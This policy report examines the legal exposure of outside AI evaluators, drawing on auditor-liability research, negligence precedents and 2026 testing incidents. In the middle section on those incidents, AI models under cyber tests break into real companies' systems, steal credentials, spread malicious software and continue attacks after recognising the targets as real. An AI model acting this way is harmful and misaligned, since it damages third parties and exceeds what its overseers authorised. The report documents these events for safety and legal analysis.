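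A firm can respond to ambiguity by averaging its guesses, weighted by its confidence in each. Suppose the large firm in the example is 99% confident that the chance of a judgment is 0.1%, but thinks there's a 1% possibility that it is 5%. The average is about 0.15%, below the break-even point, so the firm should accept and can expect to make about $127,000. A more cautious firm with the same information and assets might plan for the worst probability it considers plausible. It would then assume 5%, expect to lose $9.575 million, and decline.

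The cautious firm also cannot easily solve the problem by charging more. It would need a fee of $1.775 million if the chance of a judgment were 0.1%, and $11.575 million if it were 5%. Few developers would pay the higher fee for a $1.5 million job, and the lower fee would cover the firm only if its most optimistic guess were right.

Even in the mature market for financial audits, outsiders find litigation risk hard to measure. In *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted at least ten settlements or awards of $100 million or more that audit firms may have paid since 1998. A jury had recently found BDO Seidman, then the sixth-largest accounting firm, liable for $521.7 million, although the firm planned to appeal. Yet GAO could not determine how much risk litigation posed to the firms, because full information on their legal costs and insurance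 was not public.

According to Peecher and Zhou (2025), auditors systematically underestimate their risk of being sued because they don't understand everything that affects it. An auditor can follow every standard, do a good audit and still be sued by someone who misunderstood what the audit covered. If experienced accountants make this mistake, AI evaluators may well make it too. An evaluator's signature would then show that it thought the risk was acceptable, but would be weak evidence that the evaluator was right.

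Ambiguity also matters more to rich firms than to poor ones. In the example, learning the true probability could change the large firm's decision but not the small evaluator's. A developer that leaves the legal position vague is therefore more likely to lose bidders that could pay damages than those that couldn't.

### When higher damages make refusals less likely

*Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* (Laux and Newman, 2010) presents a model in which stricter liability doesn't always lead solvent auditors to refuse more clients. In the model, an entrepreneur needs money from outside investors and wants to hire an auditor. The auditor first spends resources finding out how risky the entrepreneur is, then accepts or rejects the job. As the law gets stricter, auditors reject fewer clients at first, and then more.

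In a summary they wrote before the paper came out, Laux and Newman (2009) divided an auditor's liability into three parts. Strictness is the probability that someone successfully sues the auditor after a failed audit. Damages are what the auditor then pays the investors. Litigation frictions are the auditor's other losses, such as lawyers' fees, criminal penalties and harm to its reputation.

Higher damages alone do not necessarily deter an auditor. Suppose, for illustration, that expected damages rise by $1 million. The auditor charges $1 million more. The investors now expect to recover $1 million more if the audit fails, so they offer the entrepreneur financing on terms $1 million better. The entrepreneur uses this saving to pay the higher fee, and nobody is worse off. Laux and Newman call this the triangle effect.

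Higher damages also give the auditor a reason to do a better audit. Investors can then make better decisions, which makes the entrepreneur's investment opportunity more valuable. Because a rejection would destroy that opportunity, the entrepreneur raises the fee by more than the increase in expected damages. The auditor then evaluates the client more carefully and is less likely to reject a good one by mistake.

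Lawyers' fees have the opposite effect from damages. If the auditor expects to pay its lawyers another $300,000, the investors get none of that money and have no reason to improve their terms. The entrepreneur can still raise the audit fee, but better terms from investors no longer offset the increase. The job becomes less attractive to the auditor, which evaluates the client less carefully and rejects more clients. Stricter law increases both expected damages and lawyers' fees, so the rejection rate depends on which effect is stronger.

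It is not clear how far this carries over to AI. The triangle effect requires that the people who would receive the damages can offer the client something in return. A developer's investors meet that condition, and so might a business that would pay more for a model checked by a solvent evaluator. But the owner of a computer system that an AI agent disrupts may have no dealings with the developer, and so couldn't offer it better terms in exchange for a right to sue the evaluator. For the developer and the evaluator, damages to such a person work much like lawyers' fees, and higher damages would make refusals more likely.

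The mechanism is even weaker for an evaluator that takes no fee. The U-shape is a theoretical prediction, so a legislator can't use it to judge whether a particular state's law is too strict or too lenient.

### Accepting the work and doing it badly

In Laux and Newman's model, the auditor also chooses how good an audit to do, so an AI evaluator can make a job worth taking by spending less on it and doing worse work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models this with 50 AI companies and 50 auditors, where a government pays the auditors but can't tell good ones from bad ones. Good auditors lose one unit of money on each job because their tools and staff are expensive, while bad auditors break even but never catch an unsafe company. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to cut corners.

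Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not work in the model. When the danger is high enough for good auditing to matter, companies facing a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor earns no bounty and is left with its loss of one unit. Auditors learn not to invest in quality, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the payment back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour that it should have found. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good auditor whose client behaves safely keeps the money and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while a bad auditor whose client behaves unsafely loses it and ends up with nothing. Many auditors in the model then choose to be good, but some become complacent once companies are behaving safely.

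Taking back a payment resembles liability, but the penalty can't exceed what the auditor received. Even an evaluator with few assets could repay the money if it hadn't already spent it. However, the scheme depends on the government discovering failures later, and the model doesn't include lawsuits. The model therefore shows how payment can affect the quality of AI audits, but not how much legal risk an evaluator would accept in return for payment.

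### How accounting firms choose clients

Accounting firms don't always follow the formula. In *Client-Acceptance Decisions*, Johnstone (2000) ran an experiment with 137 highly experienced audit partners. She expected them to assess the risks of a client and then look for ways to make a doubtful client acceptable, such as raising the fee, assigning different staff or planning to collect more evidence.

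The partners considered how a client's problems were related, used those problems to judge whether their own firm might lose money, and screened clients on both grounds. But they did not adjust the fee or staffing, or plan to gather extra evidence, to make a risky client more acceptable. Johnstone concluded that they mostly avoided risk instead of adapting to it.

Real decisions looked somewhat different in *Risk management in client acceptance decisions* (Johnstone and Bedard, 2003), which used one firm's records of the clients it had considered. The firm was less likely to accept risky clients overall. But when it planned to charge a higher hourly rate, refusal was less strongly linked to doubt about whether the client would survive and to the client having publicly traded shares. Plans to assign specialists weakened the link between refusal and the risk of fraud or error in the accounts.

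A year later, Johnstone and Bedard examined both the new clients that a large audit firm accepted and the existing ones it kept, in *Audit firm portfolio management decisions* (2004). The firm was dropping its riskier clients, and its new clients were less risky than the ones it kept. After controlling for risk and other client characteristics, they found no evidence that pricing affected either decision. This is compatible with their earlier result if a higher rate helps with particular risks but has little effect on average.

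The conference paper *Auditor Litigation, Audit Office Pricing, and Client Acceptance* found that audit offices raised their fees after a lawsuit over a failed audit. This is evidence that auditors charge for legal risk once it becomes concrete, but a firm may charge much less for a risk it has never experienced.

Auditors can also accept a client and write a more cautious report. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) compared financially distressed companies in states with different rules on auditor liability. Auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive if it was in a high-liability state. An AI evaluator could similarly accept a risky job and qualify its conclusions so heavily that they would be of little use.

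These studies suggest that offering a higher fee may not change an evaluator's decision to refuse an audit. An evaluator that behaved like Johnstone's partners would decline without telling the developer what fee or staffing might have changed its mind. Adding specialists might help more than raising the fee, as it did at the firm in the 2003 study, but people who can examine a frontier developer are scarce. Accounting firms also have established standards and can compare a new client with thousands of previous ones. AI evaluators have few standards or past clients to draw on, so they may find it harder to tell which risks extra staff would reduce.

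### When auditors resign

Refusals leave few public records, so much of the research looks at auditors that resigned from existing clients. In *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations*, Krishnan and Krishnan (1997) compared companies whose auditors had resigned with two groups of companies that had dismissed theirs. One group was matched by industry and year, and the other only by year. Because all of these companies had changed auditors, the comparison helps isolate why an auditor resigned rather than being dismissed.

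Companies whose auditors resigned differed from those that dismissed their auditors in ways associated with lawsuits, including financial distress and more volatile share returns. Krishnan and Krishnan also used an earlier model to estimate each company's litigation risk. The higher the estimate, the more likely it was that the auditor had resigned rather than been dismissed. They considered this consistent with the profession's complaint that the threat of litigation was depriving part of the market of audit services.

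Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, tested whether auditors resign because of litigation risk or because a client no longer suits them, and found support for both explanations. Resignations were more likely when a client's legal exposure had increased, and when auditor and client had become a poor match, probably because the auditor had changed. Clients' share prices fell when auditors resigned, and the size of the fall varied with litigation risk.

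Shu's most relevant finding for AI is that companies that had lost their auditors were more likely to turn to small auditors if their litigation risk had risen. Other studies have similar findings. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* found that when a company corrected its past accounts, the odds that its auditor would resign greatly increased, and that companies with relatively severe corrections were more likely to hire smaller auditors afterwards. *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations* found that the largest firms were more selective than others about taking on clients whose previous auditor had resigned.

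As the worked example predicts, risky clients moved to firms with less to lose. But a small firm might also take such clients because it has lower costs, needs the work more or suits them better. The studies show where the clients went but don't establish that limited assets were the reason.

Litigation risk is also hard to isolate as the reason for a resignation. Scholz (2003), in *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience*, studied the computer industry from 1988 to 1995 and found that resignations and dismissals looked similar, which suggests that some dismissals were really resignations. If so, comparing the two groups would understate how much litigation risk drives auditors away. But Scholz noted that some signs of litigation risk are also signs of an unprofitable client, which could make litigation look more important than it is. Ghosh and Tang, in *Auditor resignation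 and risk factors*, add that an auditor may leave because it fears giving a wrong opinion or doubts that the client will survive, and that these concerns often occur together.

GAO asked firms that had resigned from public company audits why they did so, and 62.2% of the 82 that answered said litigation costs had little or no importance. Only 17.1% said they had great or very great importance. GAO did not survey the four largest firms, which had the most to lose. The questionnaire also listed insurance costs and "Client/industry deemed too risky" as separate reasons, so some firms may have recorded their fear of lawsuits there.

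Changes in the market can also make auditors more selective without any change in their clients. Rama and colleagues (2006), in *Resignations by the Big 4 and the Market for Audit Services*, found that the four largest firms resigned from more clients in 2003, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules for auditing public companies, than in 2001. The clients they left in 2003 were under less financial stress than those they left in 2001. The firms appear to have become less willing to accept risk, although they may also have resigned because the Act gave them much more work for the clients they kept.

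Large audit firms have kept the largest clients despite the legal risk. In 2006, they audited 98% of American public companies with revenue above $1 billion, according to GAO. Over 70% of midsize and smaller firms said they weren't seeking large public companies as clients. The obstacle to expansion that firms cited most often was finding staff, which a firm needs even if it has little to lose in a lawsuit.

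The large accounting firms also have advantages that AI evaluators lack. The law requires public companies to have audits, so demand is steady, and a firm with more than a thousand such clients can spread the cost of an occasional large judgment across many fees. METR has only a handful of developers to examine. When a large accounting firm drops a risky client, the client can often hire a smaller firm. The evaluators with the deepest access to frontier developers are already small, and if one of them resigned, the developer would have few qualified replacements.

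## Liability for harm and leaks during testing

An evaluator can be sued over a test even if its report is accurate, because the model may attack someone else's computers during the test or the evaluator may leak the developer's secrets. Models from several developers attacked outside systems during tests in 2026, some of them from an environment an evaluator had supplied.

### The 2026 incidents

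OpenAI was running the test itself, without an outside evaluator, when the best-known attack happened. In July, AI agents it was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar.

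Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. The machines had internet access by mistake, and the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

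In the most serious incident, the model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the third, the model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

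Anthropic and an outside evaluator, Irregular, each controlled part of these tests. Anthropic called them its own evaluations and told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access. Irregular supplied the environment, including a fictional target company that happened to share its name with a real website. Anthropic did not say whose staff started the runs.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems and that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Information, which broke the story, said the model had also changed the other company's internal system. Irregular, which had told Meta about the breach, said publicly that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that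 Anthropic had disclosed and that no model had escaped from a sealed environment. Google has also confirmed intrusions during an Irregular test.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute reported the incident on August 4.

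### Who would pay for the damage

The statements from Anthropic, Meta and Irregular do not mention any lawsuit or demand for compensation against Irregular. An affected company may still sue, or may have settled privately.

To win a negligence claim against an evaluator, a company harmed during testing would have to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused its loss. Meta's statement that Irregular made the mistake would help. Anthropic's account would help less, because Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that either company could have prevented the incidents, for example by checking the internet connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran.

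Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This describes an engineering review in which nobody spends time on blame. It is not an indemnity, so Irregular couldn't rely on it to pay a judgment.

The evaluator would have some defences. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses when the parties are strangers, although a company that lost data or had to rebuild its systems might argue that its losses were not purely financial. The victim would also probably sue the developer first, since the developer has far more money.

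A developer that compensates someone harmed during testing could try to recover the money from the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator charges $400,000 for an audit and agrees to indemnify the developer for any damage caused by a faulty test environment. If a fault in that environment lets the model escape and the developer pays the victim $3 million, the evaluator owes the developer the full $3 million unless its liability cap also covers the indemnity. Commercial contracts often exclude indemnities from the cap, so an evaluator that checks only the cap could miss its largest potential liability.

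The incidents have also made it easier to say what reasonable care means. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. Evaluators should also:

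- have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision;
- check that each challenge can be solved, because models look for other routes when it can't;
- tell the model which targets and actions are off limits;
- monitor the model continuously, and end the exercise if it goes out of bounds.

An evaluator that follows these practices can more easily show that it was careful. But if it agrees to them and then skips a check, it has broken a written commitment, which is easier to prove than general carelessness. An evaluator may run a test thousands of times, so it has many chances to make a mistake.

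### Unauthorised access

Hacking is also a crime. The main American law against it is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits, among other things, intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they must usually have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, an NPR interview (Myrow, 2026), the host said that federal law already criminalises something like the Hugging Face attack. That may be true of a person who does what the agents did, but it is less clear for a company that didn't intend its model to do it, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access. An evaluator that honestly believed its test environment was sealed didn't intend to enter anyone else's systems. The Act also bars civil suits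 under it for negligent software design.

The evaluator's legal position gets worse once it knows what is happening. If its staff saw a model enter a real company's network and let the test continue, they would struggle to call the access accidental. In all four runs of Anthropic's first incident, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the attack continued. A victim could argue that the tester had this warning in its own logs. It is unsettled whether a court would treat a model's reasoning as its operator's knowledge, particularly if no human had read it at the time.

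Liability under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends heavily on what the defendant knew. The basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who know that an act is unauthorised and are reckless about whether it will impair a computer. Accidents like those in Irregular's environment would be hard to prosecute under either offence. An evaluator that deliberately connects a model to the internet after the events of 2026 takes a greater risk, because it knows what models have done before. As passed in 1990, the Act had no general defence for good-faith security research.

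### The arrests in Iowa

A contract doesn't always protect testers from arrest. Iowa's state court administration hired the company Coalfire to test the security of its buildings. On the night of September 11, 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter authorising the test, but the county sheriff had them arrested.

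The sheriff argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no right to let anyone break into it. State officials said they had not expected the testers to force their way in after hours, although the contract documents allowed physical attacks such as lock-picking. The two testers spent the night in jail and faced felony burglary charges. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

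The Iowa case was about burglary, and its facts were unusual, but AI evaluators have the same problem with permission. A developer can authorise an evaluator to attack the developer's own systems, and a test company can authorise attacks on machines it owns, but neither can authorise an attack on a stranger's website that the model finds by accident. A traditional security tester can ask for a list of targets and check who owns each one, but nobody can draw up that list for a model that chooses its own route.

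Coalfire's employees also knowingly entered the building themselves. If a model carries out the intrusion, prosecutors would find it harder to show that any person intended it. The Iowa case is therefore better evidence that unclear authority can cause trouble than that AI evaluators are likely to be arrested.

### Secrets and dangerous information

An evaluator that leaks a developer's information can be sued for breach of contract. If the information is a trade secret, the developer may also be able to sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A court can award the developer its losses and the evaluator's unjust gains, plus up to twice that amount if the conduct was wilful and malicious.

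An evaluator whose computers are hacked would more likely face a contract or negligence claim, because it did not choose to disclose anything. That may not reassure the evaluator much if the developer's loss is many times the evaluator's fee.

Better access increases an evaluator's exposure to liability for leaks. METR cannot see details of Anthropic's model architecture, which limits what it can learn but prevents it from leaking them. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which were less convenient than their own equipment but left most of the security work, and its cost, to OpenAI.

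The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator's researcher could use this protection to report a suspected crime, but it would not protect an evaluator that published the same information in its report.

Evaluators also produce dangerous information. A biology test may yield instructions that could help someone make a weapon, and a cyber test may yield working attack code. The American criminal law on spreading weapons instructions applies only to someone who intends the instructions to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use them for one. A good-faith evaluator would meet neither condition. Export controls pose a greater risk, because the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent. If a model's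 answer contains controlled technical information, showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. Evaluators would have to judge in each case whether this applies, since the rules exempt published information and a model may be repeating it.

Even investigating an accident can create new risks. Records of the Anthropic incidents include information that the models took from real companies. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the victims. It was also discussing letting METR review all the transcripts. A reviewer with that access could end up holding the companies' passwords or customer records, and would have to protect them even though it had no part in the original test.

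### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October showed that exchanging information can be risky for a developer's own staff. The company dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company had told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations,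 which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed in their open letter, and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

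OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. These accounts include no claim that OpenAI threatened or sued an evaluator. But an organisation that receives a trade secret can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that its source was breaking a duty of secrecy. An evaluator could therefore face a claim if a developer later decided that a helpful employee had said too much.

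Evaluators and developers can address liability for leaks by agreeing in advance who can share what. OpenAI's strict rules on Apollo's conversations with staff give Apollo some protection against a claim that it obtained or published information without permission. A less restrictive contract could state that the evaluator may rely on anything an employee tells it in an approved interview, even if the employee broke an internal policy.

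The three researchers said their dismissal had frightened former colleagues, and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissal as a reason to work less with METR. OpenAI instead announced new work with METR in November, but that does not show whether employees now speak less freely to evaluators.

### Answering investigators

An evaluator may also have to hand over records even when nobody has accused it of anything. Complying takes time and legal advice, and a small organisation may have no lawyers of its own.

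So far, the public demands have gone to OpenAI. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, including those on how it kept evaluations safe. They also asked it to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

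The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) goes further, because it legally requires OpenAI to produce documents. It covers every relevant document in OpenAI's possession, whoever prepared it. That would include an evaluator's draft report or emails if OpenAI had copies and they concerned the attack or the tests that led to it. OpenAI must also identify every employee, officer and agent involved in those tests. An outside tester might count as an agent if it was acting for OpenAI. The subpoena does not order evaluators to produce anything.

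California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

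California's lawsuit names two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). California plaintiffs often include such placeholders, and there is no sign that the state has evaluators in mind. Still, its argument that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight could also be made against an evaluator that supplied such an environment.

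There is no known public evidence that the California case has reached evaluators' own records. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Some of those could have gone to evaluators, but the state's description does not name the recipients.

That could change if the case continues. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage when each side can demand evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Lawyers can usually demand evidence from outsiders too. METR and Redwood are obvious candidates for such demands because they investigated the attack, and OpenAI cited the publication of independent reports in its response to the suit. If OpenAI relies on their findings in court, the state will have a good reason to ask how METR and Redwood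 reached them.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is conducting an industry-wide investigation. There is no known public report that it has demanded evaluators' records, but its investigations are usually confidential, so an evaluator could have received a demand without outsiders knowing.

Non-profits in AI policy have already been subpoenaed in lawsuits between other parties. During its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, at his home. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his communications about a California AI bill, and he called the subpoena intimidation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode is not an evaluator, but an evaluator's correspondence could be at least as relevant to a case about AI safety.

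An evaluator can prepare for some of this in its contract. The contract should let the evaluator comply with a subpoena without breaching confidentiality, and specify who pays its lawyers if it becomes involved in an investigation of the developer.

### What safe harbors cover

To reduce these risks, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to make two voluntary promises to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers from account suspensions. Together, these would remove much of the risk from the developer itself, but they wouldn't stop a company like those in the Anthropic incidents from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

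The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. To be protected, evaluators must meet several conditions, such as not intentionally disrupting the model's availability and not using their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety. The developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

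This gives evaluators a clearer promise than most, and the time limit addresses one of METR's concerns about slow redactions. But the promise is part of a measure on monitoring models after release, so it may not protect an evaluator working inside a company on an unreleased model. It also doesn't cover claims from outsiders. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

A 2022 US Department of Justice policy addresses part of the criminal risk by directing federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. An evaluator measuring how well a model can hack might not fit that description if the model unexpectedly accesses a third party's system. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, such as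 those in the Coalfire case, or stop private lawsuits.

In the September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators also asked for protection from retaliation. If developers agreed, evaluators would have less reason to fear a lawsuit or loss of access after a critical report. But the letter isn't binding, and developers' agreement wouldn't limit what outside victims, prosecutors or investigators could do. The staff-level access the signatories wanted would give evaluators more secrets to protect.

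"Safe harbor" can also mean protection for developers. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have made it harder to sue the developer of a certified AI model over injury or property damage. Such a law might encourage developers to seek audits, but it would also give an injured person more reason to sue the evaluator that certified the model, unless the law protected the evaluator too.

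## Liability for a report that proves wrong

Even a test that harms nobody can lead to a lawsuit if the report on it is wrong. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 to test a filter that should stop a model from helping hackers. The evaluator carelessly tries only requests in English and reports that the filter works. The developer publishes the report and releases the model. A hacker writes to the model in another language and uses its help to shut down the safety controls at a chemical plant, causing a leak that injures a woman who lives nearby.

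The developer spends $20 million dealing with the aftermath. An investor loses $6 million on its shares in the developer, and a software company that built its product on the model loses $3 million when it has to withdraw that product. All three, and the injured neighbour, might want the evaluator to pay.

An evaluator whose report proves wrong was not negligent if a competent evaluator with the same access would have made the same mistake. If the developer would have released the model whatever the report concluded, the report probably did not cause any harm that followed.

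No court is known to have decided whether an AI evaluator is liable for a mistaken report. The closest precedents involve accountants, product testers and ship inspectors, and courts in those cases were much more willing to compensate people for injuries than for lost money.

### The developer

The developer has the simplest claim because it hired the evaluator, but a liability cap set at the fee would normally limit that claim to $500,000. However, in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a fire-alarm company could not use such a cap to avoid paying for gross negligence.

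Without a cap on liability, the evaluator might still argue that nobody expected it to bear a loss so much larger than its fee. That argument helped the defendant in *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993). The Bureau, a classification society (a private body that inspects ships and certifies that they meet technical rules), had certified a cruise ship that later hit a rock and sank. The owner sued for $264 million over work that had cost $85,000.

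A federal appeals court ruled for the society. It considered the gap between the two sums strong evidence that neither side intended the society to take on such a risk. It also held that the owner remained responsible for the condition of its ship, and that the law of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered, protected the society when it issued official safety certificates.

The claim in *Sundance* was about 3,100 times the fee, compared with 40 times in the example, so the evaluator in the example would have a weaker argument. METR, which takes no fee, could make the argument more forcefully. But an evaluator would be unwise to leave out a liability cap and hope a judge infers one.

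A report can also wrongly claim that a working filter fails. American law gives critics a good deal of protection in that situation. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a product-testing magazine had inaccurately described the sound of a loudspeaker. The manufacturer lost in the US Supreme Court because it had not shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. An evaluator working under contract could still face a claim that it broke its promise to test carefully.

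### The investor

Investors and lenders have often sued accountants who approved bad accounts. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. They supplied 32 copies of the certificate, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. A lender called Ultramares lost money and sued.

New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a fraud claim to go to a new trial, because auditors who certify something they do not genuinely believe can be liable to strangers.

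Many American states now use a somewhat broader rule, section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts. The Restatement is an influential summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 552, a person who carelessly gives false information in the course of business can be liable for the money that others lose by justifiably relying on it. There are two important limits:

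- The person who lost money must belong to a limited group that the adviser intended to guide, or knew its client intended to guide.
- The loss must come from the kind of transaction that the adviser intended or knew the information would influence, or one substantially similar.

California adopted this approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors had bought into Osborne, an early computer company, shortly before it went bankrupt. Its accounts showed a small profit for 1982, but the investors' expert thought it had lost more than $3 million. A jury awarded them about $4.3 million for the auditor's negligence. The California Supreme Court reversed the award and held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Outsiders must meet the conditions in section 552 or prove fraud.

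The court reasoned that an auditor depends on information its client prepares and controls, so broad liability could be far out of proportion to the auditor's fault. It added that experienced investors can protect themselves by doing their own research or paying for their own audit. The court also doubted that more liability would make audits much more accurate. It thought auditors might instead stop serving young industries in which many companies fail, because someone would sue them however careful they had been. The same concern arises about evaluators of frontier AI, though the court was making a prediction, which is not evidence that auditors would withdraw.

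British law reaches a similar result. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a company had bought shares in the electronics maker Fidelity and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had allegedly lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the auditor owed the buyer no duty. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company's management, and the buyer had used it to make an investment decision.

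The investor in the example would therefore probably lose its negligence claim. An evaluator that tests a hacking filter doesn't usually intend to tell people whether to buy shares. The claim could succeed if the developer had commissioned the report for a particular funding round and the evaluator knew it.

The evaluator may face another risk if the developer sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, an expert who consents to be named in the offering documents as having prepared or certified part of them can be liable to buyers if that part is misleading. Buyers usually don't have to prove that they read it. The expert can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. No court is known to have applied section 11 to an AI evaluator. An evaluator can avoid the risk by refusing consent.

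### The business customer

The software company's claim depends largely on what the evaluator knew about the company. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the beans' weight for a particular buyer. The certificate was wrong, and the buyer overpaid. He recovered the difference from the weighers, who knew he would pay according to their figures.

In *Otto Candies v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai* (2003), a ship buyer recovered about $328,000 from a Japanese classification society. The sale depended on the society certifying that the ship was free of defects, and the society knew that this buyer would rely on the certificate.

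If the developer told the evaluator that three banks were waiting for the report before buying the model, each bank would have a fairly good claim under section 552. A software company that found the report on the developer's website would have a weak claim, and a weaker one if the developer had changed the model since the test, because relying on an old report might not be justified.

Section 552 applies to people who give information in the course of their business or profession, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. Under the Restatement's official comments, work done in the course of someone's business is generally enough, even if nobody paid for that particular job. METR could argue that the section does not cover its unpaid assessments, but assessing AI models is its main activity, so the argument may well fail, though courts have yet to decide it.

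A customer may sue the evaluator because it cannot recover its full loss from the developer. Cargo owners sued a classification society for a similar reason in *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995). The society's surveyor had allowed a cracked ship to continue its voyage with temporary repairs, and it sank within days. The cargo was worth about $6.2 million, but the law limited the shipowner's liability, and the cargo owners recovered only $500,000 from it. They sued the society for the rest.

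The House of Lords ruled for the society by four to one, even assuming its surveyor had been careless. Lord Steyn noted that the society was a non-profit that worked for safety at sea. He thought liability would disturb the international rules dividing losses between shipowners and cargo owners, add another layer of insurance, and make societies behave more defensively.

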